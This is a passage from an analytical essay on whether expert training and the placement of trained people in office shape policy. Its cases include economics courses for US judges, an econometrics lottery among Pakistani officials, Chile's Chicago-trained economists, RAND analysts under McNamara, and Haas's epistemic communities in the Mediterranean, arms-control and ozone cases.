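| Length of sentence | +19.6% | Sensitive to the statistical method |

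Ash and colleagues measured judges' language against a list of terms typical of law and economics, such as "externalities" and "transaction costs". Because these terms rarely appear word for word in court opinions, they used software that learns which words occur in similar contexts, and scored how close each opinion came to the list. Judges picked up the concepts more than the mathematics. Their use of statistical language did not rise after the course and may have fallen.

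Earlier drafts also reported that untrained judges picked up economics language from trained colleagues. This would have mattered a great deal, because a course whose students pass on what they learn reaches far more people than it teaches. But in the 2024 manuscript Ash and colleagues describe "little evidence of spillovers", and the abstract of the published article does not mention any. They have also dropped a claim, made in the abstract of their 2022 draft, that trained judges favoured laxer antitrust enforcement. The later analysis has only about 100 antitrust cases, and most of its estimates are too noisy to interpret.

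The sentencing result is odd, since the course covered little criminal law. Ash and colleagues suggest that judges absorbed the idea of punishment as a price. If the police catch few burglars, the penalty must be high enough that burglary is not worth the risk. But an economist could just as well have taught judges to weigh the cost of prisons and the work that prisoners would otherwise do. The rise was 8 points for other crimes but only 4 points for drug crimes, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. That fits a course on which Friedman argued for legalising drugs, although such a pattern is easy to explain after the fact.

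### Who attended when

The main remaining worry is that judges took the course when they were already changing their minds. A judge who had begun to lose patience with regulators in 1981 might have applied that year, and would have voted against agencies more often in 1983 even without taking Manne's course.

Some of the evidence suggests that the course itself changed the language judges used. A judge's party did not predict when they attended, although age did, with older judges going earlier. Judges' use of economics language showed no significant trend before they attended and then jumped, and the jump was larger in the years when the course was turning people away.

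The evidence on votes against agencies is less secure. These votes already show a statistically significant trend in the three years before judges took the course. The trend disappears after several reasonable adjustments, such as allowing for how many of a judge's colleagues had attended, but Ash and colleagues accept that they can't fully rule out that judges chose when to attend. The estimates for both language and agency votes hold when every judge has equal weight in each year, but not when every case counts equally, which gives more weight to busy courts and later years.

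The sentencing data begin in 1992, so any judge with sentences on record both before and after the course attended when places were no longer scarce. The queue for places therefore does not protect the sentencing result from bias. In other ways this result is more robust than the rest, since it holds when cases are weighted equally and when judges who never attended are included.

After the two weeks of lectures, the centre also sent graduates reading material and invited them to further events, and some took its advanced courses. Republican appointees who had attended were more likely to join the Federalist Society, a network of conservative lawyers. If these later contacts changed how judges voted, part of the course's estimated effect came from them rather than from the lectures.

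### A lottery for textbooks in Pakistan

Random assignment would remove the doubt about timing. Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021), in *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, used a lottery to decide which of about 200 Pakistani officials would study econometrics, meaning statistical methods for telling cause from correlation. Daniel Chen is also an author of the study on judges. The paper calls the officials deputy ministers, but they were new civil servants still at the training academy. They had got in through an exam that about 15,000 people sit each year.

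In October 2020 each official chose between *Mastering 'Metrics*, an introduction to causal inference by the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, and *Mindsight*, a self-help book by Daniel Siegel that served as the placebo. Officials who asked for the econometrics book had a 60% chance of getting it, and those who asked for the self-help book had an 85% chance. The researchers could then compare officials who had asked for the same book but received different ones.

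Trainees in both groups wrote a 1,500-word summary of their book and a second essay on how they would apply it at work. They also watched a lecture by one of the book's authors and discussed it over Zoom, and the best essays won vouchers worth up to $150. Because the placebo group did the same amount of work for the same prizes, effort and attention can't explain the differences between the groups. The academy does not normally let outsiders assign its trainees at random, and could do so that year only because the pandemic had sent everyone home.

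The trained officials came to value quantitative evidence much more, according to *What happens when you train senior civil servants in econometrics?*, a World Bank summary by the economist Markus Goldstein. On a five-point scale, the placebo group rated the importance of such evidence at 2.7 on average. The trained officials' rating was 0.9 points higher after they wrote the essays and 1.5 points higher after the lecture and discussion. They did not value qualitative evidence any less. About six months after getting the books, they also scored 0.8 standard deviations higher in the academy's research methods assessment and 0.5 higher in public policy. The academy ran these tests for its own purposes, so the officials had no reason to give the answers the researchers wanted.

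#### Training made evidence count

In May 2021 the officials had to choose between deworming children and installing computer labs in the schools of a small town in Balochistan, a choice that officials of similar rank faced at the time. The researchers nudged them towards the computers by commenting that "IT is the future". Then the officials read a short summary of a randomised trial in which deworming had raised hourly earnings by 13% up to twenty years later. Most had expected an increase of about 5%.

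Trained officials moved their estimates towards the 13% figure, and the share of them choosing deworming rose from 40% to 80%. The change came from those who had underestimated the benefit. Officials in the placebo group read the same summary and hardly responded. Training and the written finding were complements, because the finding had much effect only on people who had learned what a randomised trial was.

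The placebo group's lack of response to the evidence is puzzling, though, because officials in Brazil moved their views about a third of the way towards a study's result without any such training. Perhaps the Brazilians paid more attention because they had bid for the information. Or perhaps the officials in the training study were unusually stubborn, in which case a similar course would make less difference elsewhere.

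The choice between deworming and computers was also only an exercise, set by people who had just taught half the officials what a good answer looked like. The officials' real budget recommendations a year after the training, which Mehmood and colleagues reported in slides for a January 2023 conference, are better evidence. Trained officials were twice as likely to recommend funding for deworming, and recommended three times as much money. They had seen no trial of renovating schools and orphanages, and their support for that did not change.

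#### How far to trust it

The Pakistani study has a stronger design than the one on judges but a much weaker public record. More than five years after the first draft, it does not seem to have appeared in a journal. EconPapers' *Details about Sultan Mehmood*, a publication list updated in November 2026, doesn't include it, and Mehmood's own website doesn't list it among either his published papers or those under revision. Chen, Mehmood and Naseer (2022) registered the trial in December 2022, sixteen months after the draft with the first results, so readers can't check whether the researchers had chosen these outcomes in advance. The registry entry lists no public data.

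No re-analysis, correction or specific concern about the data appears to have been published. That is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders can't get the data and would struggle to re-analyse it. Gains as large as 0.8 standard deviations from one book and a workshop would be remarkable in any classroom, and they need replicating before anyone plans a programme around them.

The same team has started a follow-up with 230 tax officers. Half studied econometrics, and a separate lottery decided whether each officer read experimental or correlational evidence that reminder letters raise tax payments. This would test whether training helps officials tell good evidence from bad, with actual tax revenue as an outcome. In January 2023 the researchers had the data but had not finished the analysis.

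Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2024) also ran a related trial with a different lesson, *Altruism in governance*, in which they taught junior ministers about the usefulness of empathy. Blood donations doubled, but only when the blood bank asked for the official's exact blood type. Training can evidently change what officials do as well as what they write in essays, at least when the request is specific.

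### Finance lessons for utility regulators

Utility regulators decide what monopoly suppliers of services such as electricity may charge. This depends largely on how much profit investors should earn for the risk they take, which finance theory has a standard way to calculate. Azgad-Tromer and Talley found in *The Utility of Finance* (2017), as reported by Ash and colleagues, that regulators who had been through a finance training programme set prices closer to what the theory recommends.

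Unlike the judges study, this one has a benchmark for a good decision, but that benchmark is the theory the regulators had just learned. Their decisions moved towards it, which shows that they understood the theory and used it at work. Whether customers then paid a fairer price depends on how well the theory measures investors' risk.

### Training people who already have power

All of these officials already held public posts when the training began, or had been admitted to the service that would give them one. The studies are therefore good tests of training, because the officials' access to decisions didn't have to change, but they provide no evidence about placement. A judge who learns some economics can use it in a ruling within days, while a young analyst who learns the same economics at a research institute has no rulings to make and may never get a post that involves any. For research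 programmes that train outsiders, the more relevant evidence comes from trained economists who later took office.

District judges who attended the course seem to have become more likely to be promoted to an appeals court, at least under Republican presidents. Perhaps the course made them better judges, or perhaps it helped them through credentialing, by marking them as sound on economics and introducing them to influential people.

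#### What the funders got

The course moved rulings in the direction its donors favoured. One graduate, Judge E. Grady Jolly, wrote the opinion in a 1993 case in which the EPA wanted companies to pay for a new water supply after groundwater contamination. Jolly called the agency's decision "arbitrary and capricious" and objected to its "unrestrained spending discretion". Other judges have cited the opinion more than 200 times.

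Ash and colleagues estimate that economics training accounted for a tenth of the 20-point rise in conservative voting between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s. They multiply their lowest figure for economics cases, a rise of 5 percentage points in conservative votes, by the 40% of circuit judges who attended, which gives 2 points. The calculation assumes that the effect lasted, which their method can't confirm. Mehmood and colleagues cite a much higher figure from a 2021 draft, in which economics training explained up to 30% of the judiciary's shift towards economic conservatism.

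Ash and colleagues doubt that crude propaganda would have worked, because judges spend their careers listening to partisan arguments and would have seen through it. They think the course persuaded judges because the teachers were respected economists with reputations to protect. Although a donor could not dictate what an honest analysis would conclude, it could pay for judges to hear analyses of the costs of regulation. Judges who knew who was paying could still reasonably learn from the lectures and end up, on average, closer to the donor's view.

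None of this shows that the rulings got worse. Some agencies may have been overreaching, and judges who had never thought about the cost of a rule may have needed to. But the evidence that rulings got better is thin. Later judges did not cite graduates' opinions any more often than before. Baye and Wright found in 2011 that litigants were less likely to appeal antitrust decisions by judges with economics training. Those decisions may have been sounder, or the losing side may have expected to meet more of Manne's graduates on the appeals court.

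## Did economists change policy by writing or by taking office?

Economists have written much advice for governments and held many of the posts that receive it. Politicians ignore much of the advice. Governments still impose tariffs and rent control, for instance, though most economists dislike both. In *Do Economists Make Policies?* (2014), the sociologists Daniel Hirschman and Elizabeth Popp Berman asked how a profession that politicians ignore so often can still have so much influence.

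They describe three routes by which economists influence policy. The first is professional authority, which leads ministers to seek economists' endorsement and journalists to ask them for comment. The second is economists' positions in institutions such as finance ministries and central banks. The third is a set of reasoning styles and measuring tools that officials come to use whether or not they work with economists.

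Some of economists' tools affect what officials know. Until economists built national accounts in the 1930s and 1940s, no government could say with much confidence how fast its economy was growing. Other tools affect how officials choose. A flood agency that ranks barriers by the value of the property they protect will tend to build them around expensive houses, even if nobody there decided to favour the rich. In their short OUPblog summary, *The Influence of Economists on Public Policy*, Hirschman and Berman conclude that economists matter even when politicians reject their recommendations, because their tools shape how policymakers think.

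Professional authority and institutional positions belong to the people channel, the first through credentialing and the second through placement. Tools such as cost-benefit manuals don't fit either channel neatly. A manual is a written document, and an agency that adopts it has taken up a draft rule. But someone with authority usually has to make the agency use it, and it then affects the decisions of officials who have never read the underlying research or met the researchers. Neither a citation count nor a list of former fellows would capture that influence.

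### The Chicago economists in Chile

The best-known case of economists taking office began as a plan to improve teaching. In March 1956 the Catholic University of Chile signed an agreement with the University of Chicago, supported by the American foreign-aid agency, to send Chilean students to Chicago for graduate study. Sergio de Castro, one of the students and later the group's leader, recalls in *Prólogo* (1992) that the aim was to give the Catholic University at least four full-time professors with rigorous training in economics. According to the journalist Daniel Matamala (2021), 26 Chileans studied at Chicago between 1956 and 1964.

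American officials had political reasons for paying, since they saw Chile's main economics school as full of communists. But the link with Chicago was partly accidental. JP Bastos, reviewing Sebastian Edwards's history *The Chile Project* (2023) for Econlib, explains that the aid agency first approached the University of Chile, whose faculty didn't want an American partner, least of all Chicago. The Catholic University's dean then asked for a partner such as Chicago or the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

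The graduates came home and took over the Catholic University's economics school. Juan Gabriel Valdés, later Chile's foreign minister, wrote the fullest history of the group, *Pinochet's Economists* (1995). He writes that they returned with a sense of mission as well as an education. In 1967 and 1968 they taught a course for leading businessmen, who then suggested that they help write an economic programme for Jorge Alessandri, the right's candidate in the 1970 presidential election. The programme called for freer trade and prices, a capital market and a new pension system. The businessmen running the campaign said they agreed with it but wanted to move much more slowly. Alessandri lost to the socialist Salvador Allende, and the economists went back to teaching.

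#### The Brick

Allende's government took over banks and hundreds of firms, and inflation soared. Some of the same economists, joined by others, wrote a second, longer plan, which Chileans call *El Ladrillo* ("The Brick") for its size. According to Edwards, as summarised in Daniel Kuehn's review *Sebastian Edwards, The Chile Project* (2024), naval officers alarmed by Allende arranged for the economists to write it in December 1972. De Castro says that only one member of the group was in touch with the navy and that the rest had no idea. But Edwards found evidence that all of them met the retired officer who acted as go-between, and thinks they probably knew at least roughly who the plan was for.

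When the armed forces overthrew Allende on 11 September 1973, the plan's chapters on housing, mining and public works were still in draft. Guajardo Soto (2019), in *Neoliberalism as a capitalist revolution in Chile*, reports that a publisher's staff copied the plan that day so that the generals could have it the next morning. Three days after the coup, de Castro became senior adviser at the economics ministry, according to The Brooklyn Rail (2026). He later wrote that the plan's first effect was to move almost all of its authors from the university into public service.

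The economists didn't control policy as soon as they were hired. A naval officer ran the finance ministry until July 1974, many officers opposed privatisation, and many businessmen wanted to keep the tariffs that protected them. Bunk's *When Milton Friedman Met Pinochet* describes the economists as one of several groups competing for the attention of General Augusto Pinochet, the head of the junta. In March 1975, with inflation around 350% a year, Milton Friedman of the University of Chicago met Pinochet for an hour and recommended "shock treatment". De Castro became economy minister the following month, and his colleagues took most of the other senior economic posts.

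Historians disagree about whether Friedman's visit mattered. In *Milton Friedman's 1975 Visit and the Shock Treatment*, Edwards calls the meeting a turning point. He thinks the Chilean economists would have proposed the same plan anyway, but that Friedman persuaded Pinochet to choose it over a more gradual one. According to the Brooklyn Rail, however, Chilean economists had already set out the main reforms in *El Ladrillo*, and the government was already moving towards them. The Chileans themselves also played down the visit, though they had an interest in taking the credit. If Edwards is right, Friedman's contribution was to lend his authority to an existing plan.

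#### Training, plan and opening

Similar ideas reached Chilean governments several times before they became policy.

| Period | Written proposals | Position of the Chicago-trained economists | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955–58 | Free-market plan from the Klein-Saks mission, a team of American consultants | None yet in Chile | Inflation fell from 77.5% to 17.2%; protests followed and the government did not renew the contract |
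| 1970 | Programme for Alessandri | Academics advising a candidate | Campaign wanted slower reform, then lost |
| 1973–74 | *El Ladrillo* | Mostly advisers | Some early steps, but limited influence |
| From 1975 | *El Ladrillo*, now two years old | Ministers and senior officials | Deep spending cuts, privatisation, and a top tariff of 94% replaced by a flat 10% |

Policy changed in 1975, when Pinochet backed the economists and gave them ministries. Neither the plan nor the economists' training can explain the change, because the generals had owned a copy of the plan since the coup and the economists had come home years earlier. Since Pinochet gave them his backing and the posts at about the same time, it is hard to say how much the posts added.

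Training may still have contributed much. The generals had no economic programme of their own, and Guajardo Soto, citing Valdés, reports that only the navy had close ties to economists who had one. When senior posts opened, a dozen or so people who had studied and taught together could fill them at once, which few rival groups could have done. But a Chicago degree was neither necessary nor sufficient. José Piñera, who designed the pension reform, had trained at Harvard, and Edwards took his doctorate at Chicago after leaving Chile as an opponent of the regime.

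The document probably mattered most before 1975. Writing it forced the group to settle their disagreements about who should own land, banks and mines, and it showed the navy that they had something to offer. It was less binding as a set of instructions. De Castro later said the group had even included worker-owned firms on the Yugoslav model to win over the Christian Democrats, a centrist party. Once in office, the group could drop this proposal, which they no longer needed, and the government instead sold about 200 companies by 1981, many of them to large conglomerates.

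A dictatorship gave the economists their political opening. The junta censored critics, purged the universities and kept the country under a state of siege for five years, so the economists never had to win the public argument that the Klein-Saks mission had lost. National output fell by 12.9% in 1975, which might have brought down an elected government. Valdés attributes the transformation to the combination of the economists' sense of mission and Pinochet's authoritarian rule.

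Some of the group's influence outlasted their time in office. Pinochet asked for de Castro's resignation during the financial crisis of the early 1980s, and more pragmatic free-market ministers took over. Elected centre-left governments kept much of the model after 1990 and extended parts of it. Persuasion may explain some of this, but the 1980 constitution also made it hard for the state to run businesses again. Kuehn notes that Ernesto Fontaine, who mostly stayed in teaching, brought cost-benefit analysis into the Chilean state as an academic consultant. This is Hirschman and Berman's third route, and it didn't require running a ministry. The economists in office also paid for more training. Libertad y Progreso (2011) recounts that several people who wrote the plan went to the national planning office, whose leaders sent a new group of young people to Chicago.

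### From RAND to the Pentagon

Economists also took office in Washington in the 1960s, and what remained after they left is easier to see there. Berman's *Thinking Like an Economist* (2022) begins the story at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California that worked mainly for the US Air Force. In the 1950s, RAND's economists developed systems analysis, which compares the costs and results of different ways of reaching the same goal. Two of them, Charles Hitch and Roland McKean, set out the approach in *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age* (1960).

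Robert McNamara became Secretary of Defense in January 1961. He had been president of the Ford Motor Company, where he made his name by managing with statistics. He appointed Hitch as the department's comptroller, in charge of its budget. Alain Enthoven, another RAND economist, also joined the department and later ran its new Office of Systems Analysis.

Hitch brought programme budgeting with him. Until then each armed service had drawn up its own budget, under headings such as personnel and construction, so the Air Force's bombers and the Navy's missile submarines appeared in separate budgets even though both were meant to deter a Soviet nuclear attack. A programme budget put them under one heading, with their costs for several years ahead. McNamara could then ask whether the next billion dollars would buy more deterrence if spent on bombers or on submarines. Hitch had expected to introduce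 the system gradually, but McNamara wanted it across the department within a year.

The new budget gave analysts an advantage in arguments with generals. A general who said from experience that the country needed more bombers now had to show what they would add and at what cost, and the analysts in McNamara's office were better at this. The services responded by hiring their own analysts, because even people who disliked the RAND economists had to use the economists' methods to argue with them.

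In August 1965 President Lyndon Johnson ordered most civilian agencies to adopt the Pentagon's Planning-Programming-Budgeting System. It went badly because few agencies had the staff to run it, the goals of a welfare programme are harder to state than those of a missile programme, and Congress kept appropriating money under the old budget categories. The Nixon administration dropped the requirement in 1971, though the Pentagon kept a version of the system for decades.

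Outside defence, then, the reform failed as a way of budgeting in about six years. But agencies had set up planning and evaluation offices to comply with Johnson's order, and many of these offices survived. They hired economists and commissioned studies, which gave work to new research organisations and to graduates of the new schools of public policy. William Gorham went from RAND to the Pentagon, then to the health and welfare department to run its new analysis office. In 1968 he became the first president of the Urban Institute, a think tank. Alice Rivlin, who had worked in the same analysis office, became the first director of the Congressional Budget Office in 1975.

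Berman's larger claim is that these offices spread a way of thinking that limited which policies officials would consider once agencies had built it into their procedures. In the Niskanen Center interview *Did Economists Move Democrats to the Right*, Berman describes this "economic style of reasoning" as closer to an introductory course than to what economists with doctorates do. It centres on choice, incentives and efficiency. Berman thinks it limited Democrats most. A proposal to give everyone a service as a right, for example, does badly when officials ask which recipients would benefit most per dollar.

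This history covers only one country, in a period when much else changed. Slow growth and rising prices in the 1970s would have made officials more interested in costs even if nobody from RAND had moved to Washington. The surviving offices are stronger evidence than the shift in thinking because they can be traced to Johnson's order.

### Do governments appoint people who already agree with them?

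In all these cases, the policy may have led to the appointment rather than resulted from it. A president who has decided to cut tariffs will look for a finance minister who believes in free trade. The LPE Project's *When It Comes to the History of Economics*, a review of Berman's book, argues that economists in and around government know there is demand for what they supply, including "channeling the inclinations of those in power".

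A simple comparison could be very misleading, as this invented example shows. Suppose 40 out of 100 governments have privately decided to let money move freely across their borders, and 30 of them appoint free-market economists to carry out the decision. Of the 60 governments with no such plans, 10 also appoint free-market economists. All 40 governments that had decided to open up do so, and none of the others does. A researcher would find that 75% of governments with free-market economists opened up (30 of 40), compared with 17% of those without (10 of 60), even though the economists had no effect on which governments did so.

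#### Testing it across countries

In *Neoliberal economists and capital account liberalization in emerging markets*, Chwieroth (2007) analysed 29 emerging markets from 1977 to 1999 and recorded the professional training of more than 1,500 policymakers. Capital account liberalisation means lifting controls on money entering and leaving a country, so that residents can buy foreign shares and foreigners can lend to local firms. Chwieroth treated graduate study at certain economics departments as a sign of free-market beliefs, and looked for governments in which a team of like-minded economists held the key posts.

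Governments with such a team were more likely to liberalise. Chwieroth also modelled whether governments appointed these economists to reassure investors, please political supporters or cope with economic trouble. The link with liberalisation held after he allowed for these motives.

That answers part of the objection. If a currency crisis leads a government both to hire a Chicago graduate and to lift controls, a model that includes the crisis can correct for it. But a president's private decision to open the economy would also lead to both the appointment and the policy, and the model can't correct for that because no dataset records it. A degree is also a rough measure of belief, and it doesn't separate the effect of training from selection, because students who already liked free markets may have chosen departments that taught free-market economics.

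Leiteritz, in *Sustaining open capital accounts*, compares Peru and Colombia, which both had elite economists who believed in free markets and both faced pressure from the International Monetary Fund. Both countries opened their capital accounts in the early 1990s but then followed different paths, which Leiteritz attributes to different relations between the state and business. Free-market economists may have helped to start the policy in both countries, but having them was not enough to keep it going.

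#### Central bankers

Central banks offer another test, because in many countries the law protects their governors from dismissal, and a governor with a fixed term can outlast the government that appointed them. In *Bankers, Bureaucrats, and Central Bank Politics* (2013), the political scientist Christopher Adolph used career records from dozens of central banks in rich and developing countries. He found that central bankers who had worked in private finance tended to deliver lower inflation than those who had made their careers in government.

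Adolph gives two explanations for the link between central bankers' careers and inflation. People absorb the views of those they work with, which is close to a training effect. They also think about their next job, and a governor who hopes to join a commercial bank has a reason to please bankers, who generally dislike inflation. Because the second explanation does not depend on what anyone learned, the link is weak evidence that training changes decisions.

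Adolph argues that politicians keep their influence over legally independent central banks by choosing who runs them. Governments of the right and left prefer different kinds of central banker and appoint accordingly. On this account, the objection about selection is largely correct. But the person appointed still matters, because a government that could get low inflation just by wanting it would not need to look for a governor with a suitable career background.

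#### How the cases stand up

The objection is strongest against the case of RAND and McNamara. McNamara already believed in managing by numbers and wanted more control over the armed services. If Hitch had turned him down, he would probably have found another analyst and centralised the budget some other way. The civilian agencies are better evidence because the president ordered their heads to take on analysts, and many of those heads had shown no interest in programme budgeting. Many of the analysts' offices outlived the order, which suggests that placing people there had an effect beyond what their first employers had wanted.

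The objection is weaker in Chile than one might expect. The generals agreed with the economists about Allende, but many of them disagreed about tariffs and state-owned firms, and Pinochet took a year and a half to choose. The alternatives were economic nationalists and supporters of gradual reform, who would have pursued noticeably different policies. Clark (2017), in *Rethinking Chile's 'Chicago Boys'*, goes further and calls the economists a revolutionary vanguard that designed and led the change.

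Business owners, as well as the generals, had influence. Agustín Edwards, who owned the newspaper *El Mercurio* and one of the country's largest business groups, had financed the economists' think tank before the coup. According to Matamala, Pinochet relied heavily on two conglomerates, BHC and Cruzat-Larraín, which had ties to the economists and stood to gain from opening the economy quickly. The economists may have changed Pinochet's mind about economics, but their wealthy backers already agreed with them.

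## How do networks of experts come to influence states?

Chile's Chicago-trained economists had studied together, agreed about what caused inflation and wanted the same reforms. Political scientists call a group like this an epistemic community, from the Greek word for knowledge. Peter Haas gave the term its usual meaning when he edited a special issue of the journal *International Organization* on how experts affect cooperation between states. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a subject and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Its members share:

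- principled beliefs, the values that give them a reason to act;
- causal beliefs about what produces a problem and what different policies would do about it;
- notions of validity, or tests for deciding what counts as knowledge in their field;
- a common policy enterprise, meaning a set of problems they work on together, presumably because they think people will be better off as a result.

The definition rules out many groups that try to influence policy. In international talks on whaling, Haas counts only the cetologists, the scientists who study whales, as an epistemic community. He excludes the industry's managers, who shared a financial interest, and environmental campaigners, who shared values. He expects that the cetologists would withdraw from the debate if evidence undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on. A whole profession doesn't qualify either,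 because its members want different things from government, but a school within it can, such as the Keynesians in economics.

### From uncertainty to office

Haas's theory starts with uncertainty. A government may want both healthy citizens and a profitable chemical industry, but until someone explains what a refrigerant does to the air ten miles up, ministers can't tell which policy is in the country's interest. Spies can't supply the missing information, because it concerns how a physical or social process works rather than what rivals intend. Haas thinks governments often need a crisis before they notice how little they understand.

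Governments then turn to specialists for an interpretation. The specialists explain what is causing the problem and what each policy would probably do, which may show a government that it has an interest it hadn't recognised. They also bring their own values, and can narrow the choice by declaring some options unworkable. Even a minister who calls in experts to justify a decision already made may end up adopting a different policy.

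The last step is institutionalisation, in which members take posts in ministries, regulatory agencies and the secretariats (permanent staffs) of international bodies. Experts are first consulted because of their credentials, and these posts keep them influential after the crisis has passed. Haas argues that a community's influence lasts to the extent that it "consolidates bureaucratic power" in these institutions. New ideas "would be sterile without carriers", he writes, and the carriers also act as gatekeepers, deciding which other ideas get in.

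In this theory, research influences states largely through people, but the experts still need a finding they agree on. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) gives the example of cholera. For much of the nineteenth century, some scientists blamed a microbe and others blamed foul vapours. Governments adopted their first international sanitary guidelines only after scientists settled the question in the 1890s.

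### Ecologists around the Mediterranean

In 1975 governments around the Mediterranean adopted an action plan against pollution, sponsored by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). The participants included Israel and several Arab states, as well as Greece and Turkey. In 1976 they signed a treaty, the Barcelona Convention, and protocols on dumping and oil emergencies. A protocol on pollution from land followed in 1980. In *Do regimes matter?* (1989), Haas asked how governments with so little in common came to adopt similar policies.

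His answer is a network of ecologists, some at UNEP and others in national administrations. They saw the sea as a single system that farms, factories and sewers damaged as much as oil tankers did, so they wanted controls on all of these. The region had very little marine science in the early 1970s, especially in the south, and UNEP helped to pay for training and monitoring stations. More than a hundred institutions eventually joined the plan's research programme, MEDPOL, and some of their scientists became allies of the ecologists without sharing all of their beliefs.

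Governments first signed a fairly modest treaty, and carrying it out gave the ecologists an authority at home that they had lacked. They used it to turn their governments towards new objectives and to press for broader rules. Haas's main evidence is that governments supported the plan more firmly and tried to control more kinds of pollution in countries where the ecologists had gained a foothold in the administration. Algeria and Egypt are the most striking cases, because officials in many poorer countries had at first resisted negotiating with the industrialised North at all.

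Algeria was becoming less dependent on France, which counts against the explanation that France's neighbours simply followed its lead as the strongest power involved. France's share of Algeria's imports fell from 32% to 23%, and its share of Algeria's exports fell from 22% to 13.4%. Public pressure doesn't explain much either, at least in Israel, which had only four small environmental groups.

Visible damage is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Zinc killed shellfish at one Algerian port in 1975, and waste from pulp and paper production killed fish at another in 1976. The government might have acted on this damage regardless of who was advising it. It might also have put ecologists in charge because it had already decided to act. The same objection applies to the appointment of economists.

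#### Compliance and cleaner water

Haas judged the plan by whether governments complied with it and strengthened it. Kütting, in *The new concept of effectiveness*, asks instead whether it could clean up the sea, and mostly concludes that it couldn't. The 1980 protocol on pollution from land set no emission limits and asked countries only to adopt guidelines gradually. The dumping and emergency protocols did not cover the oil that tankers routinely discharge when they load and unload, even though oil was the planners' main worry at the time.

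The plan's own research had little to do with these rules. The protocol's list of controlled substances came largely from European Community law and a similar agreement for the north-east Atlantic. MEDPOL trained scientists and produced reports, but according to Kütting its results led to almost no action. Scientists had agreed on 13 research projects by 1976 but completed only two. Haas himself found that France had blocked money for studies that might have weakened its position in the negotiations over pollution from land.

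In the Mediterranean plan, the theory's best example of experts gaining authority, governments ignored what the experts' programme found. The programme influenced them through its people, but mostly not through its reports. Haas cites press reports from the mid-1980s that the sea was getting cleaner. But the official figures combined several countries' waters to avoid embarrassing any one government, so it was impossible to check whether the coasts were cleaner where the ecologists had gained power.

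### Nuclear arms control

Around 1960, American strategists and scientists, some of them from the RAND Corporation, developed the idea that enemies could both become safer by limiting certain weapons. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin set it out in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). Their reasoning counted against missile defence. A country that can shoot down most of the missiles fired back at it has less to fear from striking first. Its rival therefore builds more missiles, and in a crisis may be tempted to use them early. Two countries that both leave themselves open to retaliation have less reason to build more missiles or use them early.

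Some of these people took government posts. Jerome Wiesner became President Kennedy's science adviser, and Halperin worked at the Pentagon in the late 1960s. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two defended sites. Adler (1992) argues in *The emergence of cooperation* that this American community played a key role in creating an understanding of arms control that both governments came to share.

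The strategists could not test their models because no two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear war. Cross reports Adler's view that their theory was in this sense "imaginary", and that policymakers made it partly true by acting as if it were proven. Experts can evidently gain great influence without having the right answer if leaders have no better way to judge.

The rival explanation is structural realism, the theory that states act according to the balance of power between them. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States in long-range missiles, and both countries faced huge bills for defences that might not work. They could have made a deal for those reasons alone. Realism doesn't explain as well why they chose to limit defences, which most people would expect to make a country safer. When the Americans put the argument for limiting defences to the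 Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, he rejected it, but his government signed the treaty five years later. Adler's account would predict that change, although by then the Americans had also begun building a defence system that the Soviets had reason to want stopped.

The case fits Haas's definition loosely. Adler describes the community as several factions with common rivals, so its members may not have shared all the beliefs the definition requires. Cross adds that the US government had originally selected the group. A later network of scientists and strategists supported US-Russian cooperation on nuclear security in the 1990s, but many of the joint programmes faltered. According to *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a study of that network, people have often blamed the failures on high-level politics and changing national interests.

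### The ozone layer

The ozone case began with a 1974 paper in which the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans a few years later, but no international agreement limited the chemicals until more than a decade after the paper. In 1985 Joseph Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, agreeing to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

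In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), Haas argues that a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic policymakers affected when governments acted and how strict the rules were. The network's methods ranged from persuading individuals to the "capture of various decision-making channels". *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart of the members Haas identified, shows how well placed they were. Robert Watson was at NASA, and Richard Benedick, a deputy assistant secretary at the State Department, led the American negotiators.

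These State Department posts seem to have mattered, because the American position was in doubt. Opponents of strict controls inside the Reagan administration forced a four-month policy review, and the network prevailed only four months before the treaty was adopted. If the opponents had held these posts, the United States might well have argued for weaker controls.

The chart also includes Benedick's superior, John Negroponte, a career diplomat. He may have believed the scientists, but it is less clear that he shared their tests of validity. If Haas counts officials as members once they are persuaded, he will nearly always find that epistemic communities have members in government.

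The science was also less settled in 1987 than it now seems. *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons* (2003), a chapter in an Oxford University Press book, describes major changes in scientific understanding after governments adopted the protocol. Delegates had to act on the scientists' judgement as well as their published results, and in such cases trusted people have an advantage over documents.

#### The companies' part

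In *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, Falkner (2005) gives industry more of the credit. The solution was mainly technological, and the companies that made CFCs were the ones that could develop substitutes, so they had great power over what governments could realistically demand. Falkner accepts that regulation forced some of the change.

Process tracing can help separate these accounts. It tests a causal claim about a single case by checking each step for evidence that rival explanations would not predict. Companies persuaded by the science should have changed course soon after new findings appeared, whereas companies mainly after profit should have changed course when their substitutes were ready to sell. DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs in March 1988, less than two weeks after a panel of scientists reported that ozone was declining over the northern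 hemisphere too. The timing favours Haas, but DuPont was also better placed than most competitors to develop substitutes, which must have made the scientists easier to believe.

### When experts lose their influence

William Drake and Kalypso Nicolaïdis studied a group of experts who lost influence because they had succeeded. In the early 1980s, governments did not usually think of banking, insurance or telecommunications as trade. A mixed group of academics, lawyers, journalists, officials and industry specialists persuaded them to include services in the world trade talks. In Cross's summary, governments had seen opening these markets as risky until the experts convinced them that it would benefit everyone. Governments then needed the experts less, because the remaining work was largely bargaining over whose markets would open, and ministries and companies knew their own interests.

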